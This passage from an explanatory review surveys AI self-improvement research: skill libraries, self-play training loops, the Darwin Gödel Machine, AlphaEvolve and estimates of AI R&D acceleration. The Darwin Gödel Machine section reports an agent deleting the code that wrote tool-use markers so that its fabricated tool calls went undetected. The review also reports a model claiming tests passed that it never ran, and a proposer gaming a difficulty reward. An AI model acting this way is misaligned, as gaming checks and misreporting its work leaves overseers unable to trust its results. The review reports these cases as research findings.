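| Can another model use it? | Often | Not without training |
| Main risk | The agent ignores it, or follows it when it is wrong | The model gets worse at other things |

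An agent can store what it learns in both its weights and a skill library. *Skill-V* (2026) trained a model while developing its skill library on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The trained model completed 88.99% of tasks with its initial library and 95.30% with the final one. The weights were the same in both tests, so the final library must have contained useful knowledge that the weights did not.

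### GenericAgent's unattended practice

By 2026, agents for everyday computer work were also writing and revising their own skills. GenericAgent, for example, saves written procedures and scripts after it completes a task. It is supposed to keep only what it has confirmed by running something.

It can also practise when nobody has given it a task. A small program checks at regular intervals whether to start a session, and if so sends a fixed prompt that directs the agent to its exploration procedure. If it has no tasks waiting, the agent lists some candidates and scores each one:

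score = 0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × usefulness + 0.2 × novelty

Breadth is high for categories in which the agent has few skills, and depth is high for skills it uses often. The language model estimates usefulness and novelty. A task with a breadth of 6, a depth of 5, a usefulness of 7 and a novelty of 4 would score 1.8 + 1.0 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 5.7. The agent then works on the chosen tasks in a temporary folder, tests what it makes, and writes a report even if it fails.

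The policy also includes a rule for changing the formula's weights. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in the next 30 days, the factor that contributed most to the score loses a tenth of its weight. This is a sensible way to find out whether practice was worthwhile, but GenericAgent's developers say they don't yet have enough long-term data to know if it works.

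GenericAgent therefore proposes and orders its own tasks, but people chose to value breadth, depth, usefulness and novelty. The correction also depends on people, because users' requests largely determine which skills the agent uses.

### Whether self-written skills help

A skill library's contribution is easy to overestimate. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, the system with a growing library was already well ahead in one application, Writer, while the library was still empty, so some other part of the system must have produced that early lead. A controlled test has to compare the same agent with and without the skills.

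Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, did this with 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software. A skill here is a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts or examples. For the self-written skills, one session of the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with orders not to solve the task itself. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. These are the success rates:

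| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills can help agents a great deal, but these agents performed worse with the skills they wrote themselves. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to find out why. Some agents never opened the skills, and in one Claude Code run, writing the skill took up the whole attempt. Other agents trusted skills that were wrong. One skill listed a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and the agent's answer for the object's mass was off by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed the test to accept that reading of the units, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems. In the clearest success, the skill only recorded the answer to that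 particular task.

Part of the drop remains puzzling, because a skill that an agent never opens shouldn't do much harm. *The Regression Tax* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. Across nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks, it found that just listing a skill in an agent's context can change the agent's behaviour. Skills also led agents to skip checks they would otherwise have made. The best skills differed from the rest mainly in causing fewer new failures, not in solving more new tasks.

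The *SkillsBench* test is strong evidence that current agents can't reliably write down useful expertise in advance. It is much weaker evidence about learning from practice, because the agents wrote their skills before attempting any tasks, whereas Voyager saved a program only after it had run and passed a check. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, agents did better with skills they had created than with none, but not as well as with human-written ones.

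Agents can get worse as they store more skills. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), agents wrote skills based on their own attempts at Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Their scores rose at first, but they lost most of the gain as the library kept growing. A flawed skill could influence the skills the agent wrote after it, so deleting it later recovered only a small part of the loss. Checking each skill before saving it worked much better. With three separate checks, the agent improved in every round and reached 72%, with a library about a fifth of the size. That library also helped four other models.

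Revising skills causes similar trouble. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites a small experiment on SkillLearnBench that revised model-written skills over four rounds, based on the agent's own attempts. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. *EvoGuard* (2026) found that when agents rewrite a skill after every task, the rewrites vary widely in quality, so an agent that adopts every new version can replace a good one with a worse one. Yet several of the methods compared in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) save any revision that differs from the previous version and has a valid form, without testing whether it helps.

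A library of individually good skills can still cause an agent to fail at a task. In *Not All Skills Help* (2026), an agent missed a size limit because it was following irrelevant rules, including one about checking music playback on Spotify. It succeeded once the software hid those rules for that task. This problem may not be universal, since *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that replacing agents' task-specific skills with a large accumulated set made almost no difference.

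A model may be able to learn which skills to keep. *SkillOS* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to manage a library of skill files for other models. The trained model managed the library better than a much stronger Gemini model without the training. On ALFWorld, the training raised the success rate of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.5 percentage points.

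## Language models trained on problems they set themselves

SIMA 2 practised tasks that a separate model had set. Researchers have also trained language models on problems that the same model, or a copy of it, writes. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, where people would otherwise have to write both the questions and the answers. The loop has four steps:

1. A task proposer writes a problem.
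2. A solver, which may be the same model with a different prompt, attempts it several times.
3. A checker scores each attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the solver more likely to repeat its successful attempts, and makes the proposer more likely to write problems of a useful difficulty.

The attempts therefore do two jobs. Each score helps to train the solver, and the average score indicates how hard the problem is.

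### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model in both roles and a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, as the checker. Every problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of them:

- **Deduction.** Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- **Abduction.** Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
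- **Induction.** Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The interpreter tests it on examples the solver hasn't seen.

If a program doubles a number and adds one, a deduction problem might be to find its output for 3, and an abduction problem might be to find the input that gives 9. An induction problem would be to work out the program, given that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 5.

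For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The interpreter supplies the output, so the model doesn't need to know the answer to its own problem. The interpreter also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. The proposer's prompt includes a few of its earlier problems and a request to write something different. The process began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

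If *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid problem is

reward = 0 if *r* = 0 or *r* = 1, and 1 − *r* otherwise

With eight attempts, this compares with the learnability formula as follows:

| Successes | *r* | Proposer's reward | Learnability, *r*(1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

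The reward is highest (0.875) for a problem that the solver gets right only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem that the solver can occasionally guess may therefore receive a higher reward than one it has partly learned to solve.

The table compares the paper's model with others from the same Qwen2.5-7B family that were trained on problems people had collected. CodeR1 used coding problems, while ORZ and Oat-Zero used maths problems. The last column gives each model's improvement over the version it started from.

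| Model | Collected problems | Coding | Maths | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 | 8.8 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 | 0.7 |
| Oat-Zero | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 7.6 |

Absolute Zero had the best average, although its lead in coding was tiny and the models trained on maths were better at maths. The most impressive result is that its maths score rose by 15.2 points after it had practised only on code. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, however, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, while a method that used human problems gained 4.5. Larger models benefited more, with gains of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

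So for small models, problems they set themselves can be about as useful for training as problems written by people. But "zero data" means only that nobody supplied a set of training problems. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and people had chosen the three kinds of problem.

Training the proposer also contributed less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw its earlier problems, and to 43.3 when it could write only deduction problems. Variety in the problems seems to have mattered more than teaching the proposer to aim at the right difficulty. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) runs the loop without training the proposer.

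Zhao and colleagues call for oversight of such training, partly because the Llama version once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange passage is weak evidence of a model's goals, but the method does remove the stage where a person would normally look at the training problems.

### Answers by majority vote

Most questions don't come with an interpreter that can answer them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore let the solver vote. They made two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn. The solver answers each maths question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

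1 − 2|*p* − ½|

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

After three rounds, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had gained about 6.5 points on maths benchmarks. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it scored 49.9, while the same model trained on human-labelled problems scored about 50.6. But the labels became less reliable as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 200 questions from each round, and found that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini was harsher:

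| Round | Maths score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% |

By this check, the model was still improving when more than half of its labels were wrong. A much smaller model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right. Wrong labels therefore can't fully explain the decline, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model less varied and amplifies its biases.

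Training on wrong answers could still help the solver. It is rewarded for agreeing with the answer it already gives most often, so much of the early gain probably came from answering more consistently. When one model both set and solved the problems, its labels were worse from the start and its score fell after the first round. Absolute Zero could use one model more safely because the interpreter's output doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

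### Problems from documents and websites

A proposer with no information beyond the solver's has trouble generating new questions. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer passages from 20,000 web documents. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, while the solver receives only the question.

Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to ask for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later, it used the same passage to invent an alien planet whose moon causes perfect eclipses, and asked for the distance to the planet's star. When Liu and colleagues tested an early version of the solver, its success rate fell from 55% on early questions to 35% on later ones, confirming that the questions had become harder. On questions from an early proposer, the solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85% over training.

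On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, SPICE raised the average score on maths and general reasoning tests from 35.8 to 44.9. R-Zero reached 39.5 and Absolute Zero 40.7. In another comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with its documents and 40.7 without them. The documents helped, but people wrote them, so the improvement depends on a new supply of human knowledge.

SPICE also compares different rewards for the proposer. Its own reward peaks at a success rate of one half and gives about 0.82 for two or six successes out of eight. The average was 44.9 with this reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. But when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave Absolute Zero a reward that also peaks at one half, its accuracy dropped by 2%, so the best reward evidently depends on the rest of the system.

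*WebRL* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, applies a similar idea to agents that operate websites. It creates new tasks from ones the agent has failed, and a trained model judges whether the agent succeeded. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, this raised the success rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 4.8% to 42.4%. A larger Llama model trained the same way reached 47.3%, compared with 17.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. It is unclear how much the generated tasks contributed. *WebAgent-R1*, a later and simpler method, brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 44.8% by rewarding it for completing tasks.

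### DéjàQ and the problem of invalid problems

*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) applies MAP-Elites, the grid-based archive method, to maths problems. The archive sorts the problems by setting, such as economic or recreational, and keeps or discards them according to their learnability. A language model writes new versions of the problems and trains on the evolving archive.

The model can make three kinds of change to a problem. One of the original problems asks how long a fog bank will take to cover a city 72 miles across if it covers 9 miles every 256 minutes. The model can move the fog to a scientific experiment, or add an irrelevant sentence about it creeping over rooftops, and the answer is still 2,048 minutes. The model can also change the mathematics, for instance by making the fog slow down as it crosses the city, but then it has to work out a new answer.

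With all three changes, accuracy on school problems like the original ones rose from 88.0% to 94.1%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose only from 68.0% to 69.6%, which is within the margin of error, so there is little evidence that the training helped with very different problems. Training on the original problems without evolving them lowered accuracy on both tests.

Röpke and colleagues then asked GPT-5-mini to look for invalid problems, such as ones with a wrong stored answer. Before training, 43.7% of the problems were invalid when the model could make all three changes, and 22.2% when it could change only the setting. At that stage, problems with high learnability were less likely to be invalid, so the score worked as a filter, but after training they were more likely to be invalid.

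This is probably because a strong solver gets nearly every sound problem right, which brings the learnability of those problems close to zero. If a problem's stored answer is wrong, the solver may match it only occasionally, so the problem looks usefully difficult. DéjàQ's training rewards the model only for solving problems, and Röpke and colleagues suggest also training it to write better ones.

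### Repetition, gaming and the longest run

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, so, as *R-Diverse* (2026) points out, the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds or keep testing one skill in different words. R-Diverse compares questions across rounds and by the reasoning they require, and it improved for five rounds, while R-Zero usually stalled or declined after three. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer stagnates early, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this stagnation.

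Other systems have got past the third round. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model working with images was still improving in its fifth round. According to *SPADE* (2026), PasoDoble went beyond R-Zero's plateau by giving the proposer and solver a knowledge base from pretraining. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to keep the proposer on track. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) analyses 15 rounds on optimisation problems, where software can check the answers. Its method discards problems the solver always or never gets right.

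*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the longest run so far of a language-model proposer and solver. The run lasted 200 rounds, and the models produced over 6 billion tokens, or small pieces of text. The aim was to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each statement the solver hasn't proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. Another copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly written the new statement is. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty.

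Without the Guide, the proposer learned to game the difficulty reward by writing long statements full of alternatives joined by "or". Such statements eventually made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original statements. The solver got more problems it could learn to solve, but they helped it less with the original ones.

However, the Guide's overall benefit was modest. Bailey and colleagues project that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the statements with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Showing the proposer which statements remained unproved mattered more. A version with neither this information nor the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original statements. Keeping the proposer fixed also worked less well, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote. Absolute Zero's run was much shorter,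 which may be why training the proposer made so little difference there.

Under another common training method, the solver's attempts became so similar that it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer then earned almost no reward and couldn't learn.

*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses a weakness of all rewards based on success rates, which measure how hard a problem is but not what the solver learns from it. It calculates how training on a new problem would change the solver and compares this with the effect of training on a reference problem. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in the same direction. This is a sensible remedy, but someone has to choose the reference problems or examples.

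### New abilities or better use of old ones

These results could mean that the loop gives the model a real curriculum that teaches it new things, or only that it helps the model use what it learned in pretraining. Evidence that the problems get harder, such as the test of SPICE's questions, doesn't settle this, because practice on harder problems could also help the model use abilities it already had.

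A better test gives the original model many attempts. The measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If training has only made good answers more frequent, the trained model will do better with one attempt, but the original should catch up as *k* increases. Chae and colleagues found this pattern with two Absolute Zero models. The original models were slightly ahead at high *k*, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

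Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that Absolute Zero can't produce solutions to which the original model gave zero probability. The argument is sound, but it rules out little, because language models give some tiny probability to almost any text. Even a proof that the original model would find once in a trillion attempts counts as within its reach. A method that lets the model find such a proof regularly has, for practical purposes, created a new ability.

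*Ring-Zero* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. This suggests that training first extends what the model can do and later makes it more reliable. However, *Ring-Zero* attributes even the early rise to patterns that were dormant after pretraining.

Bailey and colleagues provide the best evidence for a real curriculum in a pretrained model. Their method proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because it had made 8 million attempts and ordinary training only 4 million. But their method made steady progress on these statements from the beginning, and it also beat repeated sampling from the original model. Their small model eventually proved more statements than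 a model almost a hundred times larger, although the larger model had only four attempts at each statement.

The cleanest way to rule out stored knowledge is to start both models from random weights, as Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. One model writes short programs, and the other learns to predict the bytes they produce. They reward the first model for programs that would push the learner further in the direction in which it has recently been changing, which is a form of learning progress. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can make its output unpredictable by inserting random bytes, which is the noisy television problem again.

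The learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images and speech as training continued to about 34 billion tokens, although it had never trained on any such data. It also improved much faster than a learner that received random programs from a fixed distribution. The researchers used real text and DNA to choose some training settings, but this leak of real data seems too small to explain the result.

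A self-made curriculum can therefore teach something new. But predicting bytes is very different from solving problems, so it doesn't follow that Absolute Zero's gains came from new knowledge. Most plausibly, short training runs on pretrained models mainly draw out abilities the models already have, and long runs aimed at specific hard problems can teach new ones.

### What the checker leaves out

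The loop works best where checking is easy and exact. Even in programming, Absolute Zero excludes programs that involve chance, because their output can't be verified simply. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, gives the proposer no reward for tasks whose completion can't be verified. This protects the training, but it also teaches the proposer to avoid such goals.

Majority vote doesn't solve the problem, since ten good poems will all be different. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero can't easily handle creative writing or dialogue. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) adds that without a success rate, the proposer has no measure of how hard its tasks are, so they may swing between trivial and impossible. The proposer also tends to favour tidy, familiar tasks over rarer and more demanding ones.

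Bailey and colleagues argue that checking may not have to be perfect, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they often misjudge their own answers. R-Zero's early rounds partly support this, but its questions had definite answers even when the labels were wrong. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies the quality of feedback as a central constraint.

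Even a perfect checker would check only the answers, not whether the problems are worth solving. Lean verified every proof that Bailey and colleagues counted, yet the proposer increasingly produced pointless problems. To prevent this, the researchers supplied the statements to prove, read the proposer's output during a long trial run, and wrote instructions for the Guide on which flaws to mark down.

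## Systems that redesign AI agents

A language-model agent depends heavily on its harness, the software around the model. Harnesses are ordinary code, so an agent that can program can also rewrite its own. Some researchers now let a trained model redesign its harness as a way to pursue Jeff Clune's 2019 proposal to automate the design of AI.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this about an AI system, since a new tool that helps one model may confuse another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a change helps. Jenny Zhang previously led the work on OMNI, and Clune is one of the paper's senior authors.

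### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with a single coding agent. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them. Its language model never changes, so the system can improve only the code around the model. It repeats five steps, producing one new agent each time:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working children are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
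2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the most promising agents get the longest tests.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

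One of the most productive changes was a simple editing tool. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. Agent 24 had a tool that replaced one exact passage with another, and returned an error if the passage was missing or appeared more than once. Many later agents descended from Agent 24. Another attempt at a better editing tool was much more complicated, with three editing modes and a check that refused large changes. Zhang and colleagues found that such differences in implementation could greatly affect performance, so it helps to try several versions of the same idea. Other agents learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

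### What the archive and self-modification added

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which involve fixing problems in existing Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is more trustworthy, because an agent chosen as the best of many on 50 tasks probably owes part of its score to luck.

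Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent, unchanged | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. It kept one bad change from becoming the basis for everything that followed, and it let the system build on agents that looked unpromising. The best agent's line of descent twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent. This is the stepping-stone argument again, except that here people had set a clear objective.

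Self-modification also helped, but the evidence for this is weaker. On Polyglot, the full system solved five more of the 50 tasks than the version in which the first agent made all the changes. The full system did perform consistently, averaging 40.7% over three runs.

To find out whether the improvements depended on a particular model, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the first and best agents:

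| Agent developed on | Model during development | New model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

"Darwin Gödel Machine" concludes that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the gains on Polyglot with other models are tiny. The first agent scored higher on Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.0%) than the best agent did with o3-mini (30.7%), so changing the model helped more than 80 rounds of redesign. The improvements carried over better between benchmarks. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the first agent's score, although the best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5%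 on SWE-bench.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to make up tool use when its input was very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, but it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues ran the system again to try to stop this behaviour.

To detect imitated tool calls automatically, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points.

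One agent reached the maximum score of 2 after two changes to its code. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still make things up, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. Another agent scored 1.67 and did reduce the problem, partly by removing made-up tool use from the model's output. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

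Self-modification makes it harder to prevent an agent from gaming its score, because the agent could change the code that produces the evidence used in the test.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies a similar evolutionary search to other problems. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. Gemini models generate edits, and AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of good and varied programs to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method.

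AlphaEvolve searches for a program that solves the user's problem, while its own search procedure stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for a better coding agent, which then makes some of the later changes. In both systems, people decide what earns a high score.

AlphaEvolve has also improved the models it runs on, though less directly. It found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut training time by about 1%. Engineers chose which calculation to improve and applied the result.

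### Whether better agents are better improvers

For self-improvement to build on itself, an agent that is better at its tasks must also be better at making the next improvement. Zhang and colleagues assume this holds for coding agents, because changing an agent's code is a coding task. Their results provide some evidence for this, since 51.3% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes.

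A high score is still an indirect sign that an agent will have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search with a measure that covers a whole clade, which is an agent and all its descendants. An average coder can then rate higher than an excellent one if it has much better descendants.

Another approach lets agents change the improvement process itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't change how it picks parents or what it keeps in the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, and calls both systems "fully open-ended". But Hughes and colleagues' definition requires an endless supply of new and learnable agents, which an editable procedure doesn't guarantee.

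Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tested the improver more directly. They used a model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B, to do research tasks, judge the results and improve its own way of working. The improvements took the form of workflows, written plans that divide a task among several copies of the model. A workflow gives each copy a role and instructions, says what it should report back, and sets the order of work. Each cycle had two stages:

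1. For each task, the model carried out a workflow, compared the result with its best so far, and used its own feedback to write a new workflow.
2. It then ran the best workflow 18 times, ranked the results, and trained on the records of up to 15 of the best runs. The researchers removed the workflow from the training prompts, so the model had to learn to organize the work without being told how.

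The model trained on eight tasks that GPT-5.5 had written in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After two cycles, its score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four research benchmarks, a measure that reflects both better work and shorter output. On MLR-Bench, the score itself rose from 1.58 to 2.40, but on DSBench it rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, so nearly all the gain there came from using fewer tokens. The score on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 37.3 to 35.2, within the margin of error.

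Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the trained model's work with the original model's on three new tasks. The two judges preferred the trained model's work 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Three tasks and two cycles are too few to establish a trend, but the larger second gain would fit a process that speeds up. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model's growing skill at writing and judging workflows may partly explain that gain.

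The more informative test changed only the writer of the workflow. The original model carried out its own workflows and those written by the model after one cycle of training. The trained model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. Since the original model carried out both sets, the trained model must have become better at writing workflows, even though it had trained only on doing the tasks. However, it had trained on most of the 12 test tasks, so the advantage might be smaller on new ones.

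It also became a better judge, agreeing with the stronger models' verdicts 93% of the time after two cycles, up from 73%. But judging was probably not the main difficulty, because using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less than having it write the workflows too.

Wu and colleagues concluded in their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that some systems get better at producing later improvements, but only in limited settings. They also found that existing studies had not shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates. Lee and colleagues' experiment, published a month later, is consistent with both conclusions.

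### How much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic

Acceleration of AI R&D is easier to find where people and AI work together. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, using internal data and about 15 interviews. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, and it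 is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

The index is a somewhat shaky basis for the estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

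Doubling the rate of progress would take much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough calculation. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *C*. In a simple economic model,

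rate of improvement in methods ∝ *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

where *a* is the importance of labour. If *C* stays on its old path, making methods improve *s* times as fast requires *s*^(1/*a*) times as much labour. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so *a* is one half and the answer is *s*², or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve.

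The result depends heavily on *a*. If *a* were 0.7, the range would be about 2.7 to 4.8 before the last adjustment. The staff's figure somewhat supports Cotra's higher one, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

Cotra and Mowshowitz (2026) both warn in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation puts extremely capable AI less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The extrapolation still assumes that AI will keep taking over the parts of research that people do now, including deciding what to work on.

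People still set the direction. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

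*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that research direction will soon be automated. In a study from the summer, researchers gave agents the questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but even with the questions supplied, they were poor at choosing hypotheses and recognizing when an approach had failed. In METR's own tests of judgement, staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Agents could improve at these skills quickly, but success is harder to check automatically, which makes the skills harder to train.

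### Changing the means but not the objective

Nearly all of these systems search for better means to an end that people have fixed:

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve the user's problem | The user's scoring function |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and routine | The language model, the benchmark and the rules for picking parents |
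| Lee and colleagues' method | The workflows and the model's weights | The tasks and the instructions for judging them |

Lee and colleagues' method is a partial exception because the model that judges the work also changes during training, which means its standards can shift. In this experiment, they moved closer to those of stronger models, but nothing in the training loop would have corrected them if they had moved further away.

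Zhang and colleagues suggest developing the tasks alongside the agents, so that improvement is no longer tied to a single objective. POET did something similar with walkers and obstacle courses, although its designers still decided what counted as a good course. Letting a system set its own objective would be risky. When the agent deleted the markers, the researchers could tell that it had cheated because they had fixed the objective themselves. If it had been free to change the objective too, it could have chosen one that it already met.

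## Observations of agents left without a task

Systems that redesign agents still use an objective that people chose. Researchers can also give an agent no objective and observe what it does. In the most detailed study of this kind, the island experiment, Cloos and colleagues also tested what the agents had learned.

### The island

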